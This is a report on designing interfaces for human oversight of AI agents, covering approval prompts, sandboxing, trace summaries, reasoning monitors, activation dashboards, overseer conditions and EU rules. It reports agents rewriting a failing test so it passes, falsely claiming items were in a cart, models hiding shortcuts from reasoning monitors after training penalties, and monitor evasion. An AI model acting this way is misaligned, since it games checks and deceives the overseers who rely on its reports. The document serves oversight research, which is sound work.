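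This advice works only if people read the requests they reserve for their own approval. The testers' 13.6% is a poor record for a safeguard on a live database, and in Wu and colleagues' survey, developers in safety-critical work reported more unread approvals than others. Switching a whole session to manual approval removes the automated check and brings back the routine prompts that get people into the habit of clicking yes. In Claude Code, a user can require a prompt for particular actions in any mode, so it seems better for the developer to keep auto mode and require a prompt only for actions that touch the live shop. With one or two such requests a day, the developer could spend several minutes on each.

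The display should make these requests look different from routine ones. It could show the developer's original instruction, what will change and whether the change is reversible. It could also ask for a decision that people can't make by reflex, such as which of two databases the agent may alter. Nobody seems to have tested whether this kind of prompt holds people's attention over months of use.

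### How OpenAI's Codex handles approvals

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reduces the number of approval requests by limiting where the agent can act. It runs in a sandbox, a restricted area that the computer's operating system enforces. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that, by default, Codex can read files, edit them and run commands within the project's folder without asking, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. Those requests go to the user unless the user switches on Auto-review, which has a separate agent decide. OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that this changes only the reviewer, not the sandbox or its limits. Claude Code, by contrast, now uses an automated reviewer by default.

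Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

The developer's three agents take about 120 actions an hour. At the same rates, the sandbox alone would produce about nine requests an hour, compared with 36 in the earlier budget. With Auto-review, an agent would stop to ask about once every 28 hours. Requests that rare are unlikely to cause approval fatigue, but the developer may have forgotten what the agent was doing by the time one arrives, so the prompt has to supply the context.

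A sandbox's limits don't depend on a model's judgement, but it can only separate actions by where they take place. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not review anything that happens inside the sandbox. The altered tax test in the invoice example is inside it because the test is an ordinary file in the project's folder. Codex would change the test without asking, and so would Claude Code in auto mode, which lets edits to project files through without running the classifier. The developer would have to find the change in the agent's trace or in the finished code.

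## What to show: action traces, summaries and readings from inside the model

If an agent alters a test without triggering a permission request, the change still appears in its trace, but the developer will notice it only if the display makes it easy to find. A display can show the agent's actions in full or as a summary. It can also show the reasons the agent gave, or an activation reading, which is a score computed from the model's internal activity. Before including any of these, a designer should ask whether an overseer can read it at a glance, whether it is accurate and what the overseer can do with it.

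### What people miss in a full trace

A full trace takes a long time to read, and people who have one still miss errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research system for agents that use websites. Its display lists the plan, every action and a summary of each group of actions, next to screenshots of the pages the agent visited.

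In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent whenever they liked. Many of the results were still wrong:

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---:|---:|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online order | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which affected the price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

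The trace was sometimes false. One participant added two side dishes to the pizza order and read in the trace that all three items were in the cart, but the cart contained only two. A screenshot would have shown the mistake, so a display should link each claim in the trace to evidence that the agent did not write.

Participants found the text and screenshots repetitive, and many wanted to do other work while the agent ran. Several looked mainly at the final result or opened the trace only if the result seemed odd.

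### Three ways to summarise a trace

The second study tested whether a summary would help. Participants saw a question, the agent's finished answer and one of three summaries, and then judged whether the answer was correct. The full trace was always available.

The flowchart showed the main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation summary was a short written account of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, each ticked or unticked, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

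| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not how well the agent carried them out. For the invoice task, it might read "run tests, fix failing test, run tests again", which makes altering the test look like good work.

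The specification directs attention to the result and can also show what the agent failed to find. Participants liked the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. But the specification took longest to use. People had trouble seeing how its parts fitted together, so they went back to the full trace more often than with the other summaries.

These results are only suggestive. Each design had its own three questions, so the flowchart's may have been harder. Each percentage for wrong answers also comes from about two dozen judgements.

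### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot.

Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer. The effect size *g* is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples:

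| | Original display | New display | *g* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The new display probably helped people find errors faster, although the 41-second difference could be due to chance with so few participants. It did not help them find more errors, since the published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came from two right answers that people had rejected with the original display.

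Confidence was a worse guide to accuracy with the new display than with the original. People who accepted a wrong answer with the new display rated their confidence at 4.8 on average, compared with 4.2 for people who caught the error. With the original display, the two averages were almost equal. The rise in confidence among people who missed errors is uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88.

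The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. An automatic summary based only on the trace would have the same weakness. One participant distrusted the ticks because they made the system look completely certain.

A designer could keep the layout but show a tick only for requirements that something other than the agent has checked. The rest could have a label such as "agent reports this is done". In the invoice task, "tests pass" would get a tick. "Tax is correct" would get the label, because the only evidence for it is a test that the agent rewrote.

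Assumptions give an overseer more to act on, because a person can check each one. If the display lists "assumed the expected tax in the test was out of date", the developer can look up the rate and tell the agent to restore the test. Participants wanted to correct assumptions like this and have the agent continue from that point, but the test version of the display did not allow it. The researchers wrote the lists themselves, and an automatically written list could leave out the assumption that matters. Two participants were suspicious when the list was very short.

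### What the agent's reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a display can also show this text, which often reveals problems. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models' reasoning often included explicit plans to cheat on a task, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and that a second model could read the reasoning and flag these plans.

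Training can teach a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts while it keeps taking them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and the training process rewards both. OpenAI had found the same problem a year and a half earlier, and both companies advise against penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

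An overseer who relied on the reasoning would have missed about 11 of every 100 shortcuts at the lower rate and 36 at the higher one. Reasoning that mentions no shortcut would still have been some evidence that the model took none. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in one task out of ten and never mentions one that it didn't take. If its reasoning mentions no shortcut, the chance that it took one falls from 10% to 1.2% at the lower rate, but only to 3.9% at the higher one. The developer would see no mention of a shortcut in either case, and so could not tell which rate applied.

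A display can use the agent's written reasoning to warn people but shouldn't use it to reassure them. If the agent mentions changing a test to make it pass, the display should show that line prominently. A green light for "no concerns in reasoning" would be misleading, because its meaning depends on how the company trained the model. A fall in the number of warnings is just as hard to interpret, so the display could show that number next to a figure that doesn't depend on what the agent writes, such as the number of tests changed. If warnings fall while the number of changed tests stays level, the model may just be writing less about the changes.

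The text can also mention an action but give a poor reason for it, as when the agent called the tax test out of date. The developer can check this claim if the display shows the tax rule beside it.

Reasoning is too long to read at a glance, so another model usually has to condense it. OpenAI suggests using a separate summariser if a company wants to show users cleaned-up reasoning without training the model to write it that way. This protects the original text, but the summariser could leave out a warning. An overseer should be able to open the original passage behind any summary, if the company makes it available.

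For now, the reasoning of leading models is usually readable. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, from Google DeepMind's safety team, attributes this to models learning from human language, but the team is also preparing for a time when monitoring the reasoning no longer works. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, summarising Google's safety report in *Gemini 4 Argon*, writes that the model can often evade this monitoring when it has an incentive to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. Hidden plans are therefore more likely to go unnoticed on simple tasks, which overseers may also check least.

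### Dashboards for a model's internal state

If a model's text can leave out what matters, a display could instead show measurements of the model's internal activity. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at each layer. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to recognisable properties, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request.

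In 2023, the researchers Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg proposed that chatbots should have a dashboard, based on such patterns, showing how the chatbot represented its user and itself. They later helped build TalkTuner, a working version of the part about the user. It showed the chatbot's estimate of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of TalkTuner with 19 people.

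The estimates came from linear probes, simple formulas the researchers fitted to activations from 13,900 artificial conversations. On artificial conversations held back for testing, the probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. With real people, they were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. A gauge can therefore be much less accurate in use than on artificial examples, and its overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy for one group.

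A reading can accurately show what the model has inferred about a user even when the inference is wrong. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot was treating him as a woman. Users could also change the estimates, which exposed biases they would otherwise have missed. When the researchers set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had earlier suggested some. Changing the estimates let users act on the readings, and the effect on the chatbot's answers was evidence that the probes had found something the model used.

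Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, turned to the chatbot's own traits. They asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Half of the group, roughly, saw a chart that predicted from the activations how empathetic, toxic or sycophantic the chatbot would be. (A sycophantic chatbot tells people what they want to hear.)

People rated the chart 6 out of 7 for helpfulness, but it did not change how they revised their instructions or make them feel better able to predict unintended behaviour. Those who saw it rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.6 out of 7 afterwards, compared with 5.1 for those who did not. This is weak evidence that the chart raised trust, because the change in trust from before to after did not differ reliably between the groups. Still, a display that raises trust without improving judgement would be a poor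 choice for an overseer.

### How a trait score is calculated

The same researchers then built a version that updates during a conversation, described in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026). They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, and scored six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness.

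To find the direction for empathy, the researchers had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 write five pairs of opposite instructions, one asking for compassion and the other for detachment. The chatbot answered 40 questions under each instruction, which produced 400 replies. Another model checked whether each reply showed the intended trait, and the researchers discarded those that didn't. They averaged the activations separately for the empathetic and detached replies, then subtracted the detached average from the empathetic one. The result, *v*, is a list of numbers that represents the direction from detachment towards empathy.

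To score a new message, the system takes the activations, *a*, at the last piece of the user's text, just before the chatbot starts its reply. It then calculates how far they extend along the trait direction:

*s* = (*a* · *v*) / |*v*|²

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and |*v*|² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in *v*. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If *v* is (3, 4) and *a* is (2, 1), the score is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / (9 + 16) = 0.4. The activations extend 0.4 times as far in the direction of empathy as *v* does.

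The researchers then rescaled each trait's score to run from −1 to 1, using simulated conversations designed to produce extreme scores. The display shows an empathy score of −0.3 as 0.3 for "unempathetic". The system calculates the score before the chatbot replies, so the score is a forecast of what the chatbot will do.

### What the validation can and cannot show

To validate the scores, the researchers had a model write instructions that asked for each trait at ten levels, with ten examples per level. For all six traits, a straight-line fit to the intended levels explained at least 90% of the variation in scores (*R*² ≥ 0.90). Three people also rated a sample of the instructions, and their ratings differed from the intended levels by about one point out of ten on average.

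This shows that the scores track how strongly the instructions ask for a trait. Nobody compared the scores with independent ratings of the replies, so the result doesn't establish whether they also track how strongly the replies express it. The researchers also chose which of the model's layers to use based on the highest *R*² in the same data, so the published fit is probably a little too good.

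Another test used messages designed to bring out each trait. Those meant to make the assistant more empathetic raised its empathy score by 0.66, but those meant to make it sycophantic raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the messages did not work or the score barely responds to sycophancy in conversation, and an overseer would need to know which.

*R*² also doesn't measure whether zero is in the right place. If every empathy score were 0.4 too low, the scores would follow the levels just as closely, but the display would label a mildly empathetic chatbot unempathetic. The label changes at zero, so a designer has to check separately that the chatbot's behaviour changes there too.

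### A chart, a history and a set of cues

The display shows the current scores on a circular chart. Each of the 12 poles, such as "honest" and "sycophantic", has a wedge that extends further from the centre as its score rises. An inner ring marks desirable traits in green, potentially harmful ones in red and neutral ones in grey. The researchers chose this layout so that a user could recognise the chatbot's overall profile from the chart's shape.

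A panel below the chart shows how one trait has changed. Each turn adds a dot between the two poles, and clicking a dot brings back that turn's chart and scrolls the chat to the matching message. For an overseer, this link may be the most useful part of the design. A rise in a "cutting corners" score gives the developer little to act on by itself, but they can click the dot to find the edit of the tax test and check it.

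Changes on the chart are easy to miss because the chat updates at the same time, so the researchers added cues to counter this change blindness. After each turn, the system finds the trait that moved most, switches the history panel to it and adds a "Behavioral Swing" note to the chat. The message, the new dot and the wedge also pulse lightly.

These cues appear after every turn, even if the largest change is tiny. That may suit a ten-minute chat where people are trying to learn how the chatbot works. But an agent that takes 40 actions an hour would produce 40 cues an hour, and their alert precision would be very low because nearly all of them would appear when nothing was wrong. A display for agents would need to show a cue only when the change exceeds a set minimum.

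### What 246 people learned from the display

Karny and colleagues tested the display with 246 people, who each had two ten-minute conversations. Nobody saw a chart in the first conversation. In the second, 81 people saw no chart, 85 saw a chart that never changed and 80 saw the full display. After each conversation, people rated the chatbot on the six traits, and the researchers measured how far these ratings were from the chatbot's average scores.

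People with either chart made smaller errors than people without one, by a modest 0.36 standard deviations. The full display reduced errors more than the fixed chart did, by a similarly modest 0.32 standard deviations. The benefit came mostly in conversations with a chatbot whose instructions invited role-play, which people had found harder to judge. Only people without a chart became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot.

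The experiment used the display's own scores as the correct answers, so it shows that people can learn those scores and combine them over a conversation. Karny and colleagues argue that this requires understanding, because no single score gives the average. That is partly true, but the full display kept the score for every turn, so a careful reader could estimate the average without forming any opinion of the chatbot.

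One participant asked for advice on making friends, found the replies "very kind and empathetic" and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy. The display had scored it as unempathetic on every turn, with an average of −0.38. The participant had looked at the chart but preferred to judge the text, and the study counted this as a large error.

The score may have detected a coldness that wasn't apparent in the words, which is the main reason for having such a display, or the score may have been wrong and the participant right. In another conversation, the participant saw a fixed, out-of-date chart showing slight empathy but found the chatbot "robotic and uncaring", and the hidden score had indeed fallen well below zero. Asking other people to rate the replies without seeing the scores would be a good start, though it would not settle cases in which something really isn't apparent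 in the text.

Participants chatted with a small model rather than supervising an agent. They had no harmful action to stop and could give the chart much of their attention. The researchers suggest that a similar dashboard could monitor agents on long tasks, but it is still unknown whether it would help an overseer catch more errors.

### When a clear gauge is wrong

A gauge that is easy to read but wrong can lead people to stop checking, whereas the effort of reading a difficult trace may make them doubt it. The closest test of this so far is the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which some green ticks were false and people who missed errors felt more confident.

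The harm depends on how people respond to a low reading. Suppose a developer without a gauge catches half of an agent's bad edits. With a gauge, the developer catches 90% of the bad edits that it flags but only 10% of those that it misses, because a low reading seems to make a check unnecessary. These figures are invented:

| Bad edits the gauge flags | Bad edits caught if the developer trusts low readings | Bad edits caught if the developer ignores low readings |
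|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 86% | 88% |
| 80% | 74% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 30% | 34% | 62% |

A gauge that flags fewer than half of the bad edits makes this developer worse off than having no gauge, although it still finds some real problems. If the developer checks the unflagged edits as carefully as before, even the poor gauge helps. The last column is optimistic, because false alarms would take time away from those checks and people tend to check less when a gauge is usually reliable.

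The design should therefore draw attention to high readings and make low ones as inconspicuous as possible. A low reading could appear in grey, with no tick and no word such as "safe". The developer should also keep checking some edits at random, whatever the gauge shows.

When a reading from inside the model conflicts with the agent's explanation, the overseer needs other evidence to decide between them. If a "cutting corners" score rises while the agent's explanation sounds reasonable, the display can show the edit, the original test and the tax rule. If the developer finds nothing wrong, they can record a false alarm and move on. For a trait such as empathy, there may be no such evidence, so designers should prefer readings that an overseer can check against the agent's actions.

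### What a gauge should disclose

The most useful figures for an overseer are how many real problems the gauge catches and how many of its warnings are false, at the level where the display changes colour. *R*² is a poor substitute for these. In the 2025 study by Karny and colleagues, it was 0.90 for the best trait but 0.34 for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. On the study's five-level scale, someone who always guessed the middle level would typically be off by 1.4 levels. An *R*² of 0.34 would reduce that error to about 1.1 levels, and an *R*² of 0.90 to about 0.4. The chart still drew both traits with the same sharp-edged wedges.

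A blurred edge or a shaded range would show that one reading is less certain than another. The display should also give counts, as with an agent's reliability record, so a warning about an edit could read "Possible altered test. 16 of 20 similar warnings were real." The overseer can read this at a glance and open more detail if needed, including how many known problems the gauge missed.

These figures should be measured on the kind of work the agent is doing. A gauge tested on short artificial tasks might fail after three hours of coding, just as the probes in TalkTuner became less accurate with real people. The display should show "no reading" for kinds of work that nobody has tested. Chen and colleagues did something similar by starting every estimate at "unknown". The display should also clear the reading when the agent's model is updated, because a trait direction is specific to one model.

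Most overseers could not run these tests, because the companies behind the leading agents do not give customers access to their models' activations. They would have to rely on the company's readings. Karny and colleagues warn that a provider could make its product look safer by quietly lowering the sycophancy shown on the chart. An outside evaluator with access to the model could check the company's readings against cases where the right answer is known and publish the error rates, which the display could then include.

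## How overseers' stakes and training differ from those of drivers, pilots and nurses

Much of the research on monitoring concerns people who need a licence, train regularly and may work only so many hours. Someone who oversees AI agents usually has none of these safeguards. Their mistakes may also hurt other people, sometimes weeks later. A designer needs to know how far a finding from cockpits or hospital wards depends on those conditions before applying it.

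### Six kinds of overseer

| Overseer | Who a miss harms | Time to act | Feedback after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car driver | The driver and others on the road | A few seconds | Usually immediate |
| Airline pilot | Everyone on board, including the pilot | Seconds to minutes | Usually quick, with flight recordings for later study |
| Air traffic controller | Passengers and crews | Often a minute or two | Recordings show when aircraft came too close |
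| Intensive-care nurse | The patient | Seconds to hours | Often unclear, because the illness may explain the harm |
| Professional agent monitor | Mostly customers or other third parties | Seconds to days | Only if somebody rechecks decisions |
| Ordinary agent user | The user, an employer or customers | From no time to weeks | Whenever somebody notices |

In the Tempe crash, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, had a little over four minutes to recover after the autopilot switched off. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), guidance from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), attributes their failure partly to a poor understanding of the automation they relied on.

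How long controllers have depends on how early they notice a conflict. Two airliners flying towards each other at 450 knots each close 15 nautical miles every minute. A controller who notices them 35 miles apart has two minutes before the planes break the usual five-mile separation. Nurses' time varies more, but the guidelines that Drew and colleagues cite recommend drug treatment once a dangerously fast heart rhythm has lasted 30 seconds.

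Few people monitor agents full time yet. The closest large group may be content moderators, who check posts that an automated system has flagged. According to EDPS, they must judge each item within seconds, often without mental health support.

Ordinary users may never get feedback. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that tests coding agents. One agent had to calculate the average speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. Its answers were within the accepted range, but it had used a single fly to represent the group. The researchers discovered this only by reviewing how the agent had reached its answers.

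The six groups also prepare for their work differently:

| Overseer | Selection and licensing | Recurrent training | Limits on hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car driver | Driving test | None for most drivers | None for private drivers |
| Airline pilot | Airline licence, normally after 1,500 hours of flying | Every year, partly in a simulator | 8 or 9 hours of flying for a crew of two |
| Air traffic controller | Medical checks, then certification for particular positions | Regular refresher courses | 10 hours in a row |
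| Intensive-care nurse | State licence after a national exam | Varies by state and hospital | Varies by state |
| Professional agent monitor | No general licence | Up to the employer | No special limit |
| Ordinary agent user | None | None | None |

The entries for the first four groups describe the United States. The Federal Aviation Regulations set the rules for pilots and controllers, while states license nurses and drivers. The nearest equivalent for agent monitors is an EU rule, the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires people who oversee high-risk AI systems to have suitable competence and training. Passi and Singh urge companies to give agent users training and time for oversight, which suggests that many users have neither.

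### Which findings carry over

Findings about vision and attention apply best to overseers. Change blindness does not depend on a person's job, and researchers have found the low-prevalence effect in radiologists and airport security officers as well as students. Complacency also affects experts. If years of training do not remove these weaknesses, a developer with no training in monitoring probably has them too.

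Numerical limits transfer least well to overseeing AI agents, because they usually depend on how fast things go wrong. The two-second limit for drivers makes sense only for someone who has to watch the road, and the alarm targets for chemical plants assume that an operator needs about ten minutes per problem.

Findings from people who have practised their response to a warning may also not apply to people who oversee agents. An airline pilot who hears a stall warning has rehearsed what to do, but a developer who reads "unexpected change to access rights" may never have seen the message before, so the display has to explain how to respond as well as give the warning. It could include options to pause the agent, undo the change or show who gained access, and state what each option would interrupt.

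The most important training for overseeing an agent may be in the subject of the agent's work. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, another task was to identify when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher checked the data with a plot of the left and right front legs, which alternate when a fly walks. If the two lines did not move in opposite directions, something had gone wrong before the analysis began. He could see this almost at a glance, but someone who didn't know how flies walk wouldn't recognize the problem.

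His knowledge had limits. One of the laboratory's programming languages numbers video frames from zero, and another numbers them from one. An agent that overlooked the difference would attach every label to the wrong frame, and the plot would still look plausible.

### Do higher stakes improve monitoring?

High stakes are not enough to ensure careful monitoring. Wartime radar operators missed submarines despite having every reason to find them, and the pilots who lost track of their altitude over the Everglades were risking their own lives. Pilots may still monitor more carefully than someone watching an agent issue invoices. These cases can't settle that, because nobody knows how the same people would have done with less to lose.

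Experiments with money allow a comparison of stakes. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) showed 36 students a stream of photographs that changed every 0.8 seconds. The students had to press a key for city scenes, which made up 90% of the photographs, and not press it for mountain scenes. They did the task twice and could keep up to $18 each time.

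In one version, each mistaken press for a mountain cost 25 cents. In the other, whether the student kept all $18 or lost everything depended on a single mountain with a green outline. Students believed it could appear at any moment, but it always came after ten minutes, and the researchers analysed only the time before it.

Students in both versions were more accurate overall than unpaid participants in the team's earlier study. But in the version with small losses, their accuracy still fell over time. Among students who did this version first, *d′* fell by 0.08 per minute, or about 0.8 over ten minutes. The decline was smaller when one large loss lay ahead, especially for students who did that version second.

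The researchers expected this result if people shift their attention as the task becomes less worthwhile. With small losses, the money at stake shrinks every minute, while in the other version the whole $18 stays at risk until the outlined mountain appears. The result is harder to explain if attention runs out. Practice may also have contributed, since the benefit depended on which version people did first.

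An overseer's stakes are less vivid. The students knew that the decisive scene was coming and that they would see the result. If an agent makes one serious error every 50 hours, only one ten-minute period in 300 contains one. If each error loses $18, the average loss is 6 cents per period, and the overseer may not learn of the error for weeks.

Finishing early can also be a reward. Garner, Shuman and Robison (2024) told some participants that the length of the experiment would depend partly on how well they did. Everyone's responses slowed as the task went on, but those with the incentive slowed less and reported steadier motivation. People who oversee agents often have the opposite incentive, because they can finish fastest by approving everything.

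Esterman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's attention declined over two hours and then recovered when the researchers offered a reward. So stakes can improve monitoring, at least in short tasks with frequent signals, but the evidence does not show that they would keep someone alert for an error that occurs once a week.

### When someone else pays for the mistake

Controllers and nurses are not hurt themselves when they miss something, so personal danger cannot be the only reason to monitor well. Professional duty, colleagues' opinions and fear of losing a licence may all contribute. These motives may be weaker for an overseer of agents, who may also have an employer who wants the work finished.

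Overseers can put their employer's goals ahead of the interests of the people their decisions affect. EDPS describes a study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending who received advice from a fair or a biased AI system. They were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the biased advice, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

A second case is the system Australia used from 2016 to 2019 to recover welfare payments. Staff were supposed to review automated debt notices, but many processed them without a proper check because their targets rewarded volume. For the same reason, an employer who measures agent overseers by tasks completed should expect fast approvals.

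Delayed feedback also prevents people from learning. Suppose customers complain about wrong invoices after six weeks, and the developer works 40 hours a week with an agent that makes one serious error every 50 hours. By the first complaint, the agent will have worked 240 hours and made about five errors, while the developer's record looked perfect. A display could shorten this delay by arranging early checks on a sample of approved work. When a complaint arrives, the display should send it to the person who approved the change, along with what they saw when they approved it.

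A line such as "412 customers will receive this invoice" might also help by showing who will bear the consequences. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes overseers of agents more careful, and they could get used to it as people do to any other line.

The job can also discourage careful checking. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave subject experts 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical mistakes or decide borderline cases fairly. They also wanted a clear role and contact with other overseers.

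These were design workshops with four small groups, so they show what participants wanted, not whether it would help them catch more errors. The workshops do suggest asking overseers to make decisions that use their expertise. In the invoice example, the developer could decide which tax rule applies to an unusual sale instead of confirming that 40 ordinary edits look fine.

### What the EU requires

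The EU's AI Act places its oversight duties on companies and public bodies, not on individual overseers. Under European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk system must design it, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
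- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from features such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months in most cases, and suspend the system's use if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Before employers start using such a system at work, they must tell workers and their representatives.

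None of these duties applies yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of uses that includes recruitment, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The date for the listed uses was originally 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

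An agent that edits an online shop's code would probably not count as high-risk, while one that ranks job applicants probably would. Employers of ordinary agent users have a milder duty to help their staff understand AI.

Even where Article 14 applies, compliance will be hard to judge, because traditional testing methods cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). Overseers' awareness of automation bias is a particularly poor measure, because Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions do not prevent the bias. An on-screen warning might satisfy an inspector without changing what overseers approve. The share of planted errors that overseers catch would be better evidence.

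The EDPS's guidance is more specific about working conditions, though it offers no legal interpretation. It lists four requirements for oversight, drawn from earlier research: a way to intervene, the information needed to judge the system, the freedom to overrule it and the intention to do the job properly. Employment advisers in Poland could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into groups, but they had heavy workloads and little training, some managers discouraged overrides, and a better override button would not have fixed those problems.

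The EDPS guidance recommends that training include examples of the system failing. Bahner's experiment supports this, since people who had seen their diagnostic aid fail checked it more. EDPS also suggests asking people for their own judgement before they see the system's, and having a second person review critical decisions. The second reviewer helps most if they don't know what the first decided. Two people who each catch half of the errors will together catch 75% if their misses are unrelated, but hardly more than half if the second usually trusts the first.

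### Responsibility without control

An overseer who can't prevent a failure may still take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human with limited control absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. After the Tempe crash, for example, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, although the company had removed other protections.

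The operator had also been watching television. The idea of a moral crumple zone draws attention to the other people whose decisions made the failure likely, without excusing the operator. EDPS similarly argues that after a missed alert, investigators should ask why the system let alerts build up unmanaged, not why the person failed to stop the problem.

Passi and Singh apply Elish's idea to agent users. They argue that effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, a view of what it is doing, control over it and the ability to intervene in time. In the agents they observed, builders concentrated on intervention, with features such as pause buttons and approval prompts. The builders neglected knowledge and observation, which users need to tell when to pause an agent.

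In one example, a team of five agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces lay farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at average speed. A user who accepted the answer without reading the log would be formally responsible for a process they had no practical way to follow.

Passi and Singh want builders and deployers to share this responsibility. They recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people with enough time, authority and expertise, and that independent reviewers with access to the relevant records investigate incidents. Their fieldwork shows how difficult agents can be to check, but it covered only one laboratory, so it can't show how often users take the blame for agents' failures.

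They still expect people to remain necessary, because an agent can fail whenever it turns a goal into a plan or a plan into actions. A responsible human may also be worth keeping even if software becomes better at finding errors, because someone harmed by an agent needs a person who can hear the complaint, explain the decision and reverse it. Without such a person, a company could treat a wrong decision as nobody's fault.

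An overseer does not have to inspect every action. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did, so making overseers responsible for catching each one would mostly create someone to blame. It is fairer to hold them responsible for what they can control, such as which systems the agent may change and when it must stop.

A display can help apportion blame by recording the conditions of each decision. An entry that reads only "Approved at 15:42" suggests the developer accepted the risk. The record should add that 14 other requests were waiting and that the prompt did not show the folder name could be blank, because those facts suggest that staffing and design may have contributed.

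### Does overseeing agents erode the skill it needs?

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation" in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because a machine does it better, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The person also has to take over when the machine fails, which tends to happen in the hardest cases. But skills fade without practice, so automation makes the operator less prepared to take over. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task", in a passage that EDPS quotes.

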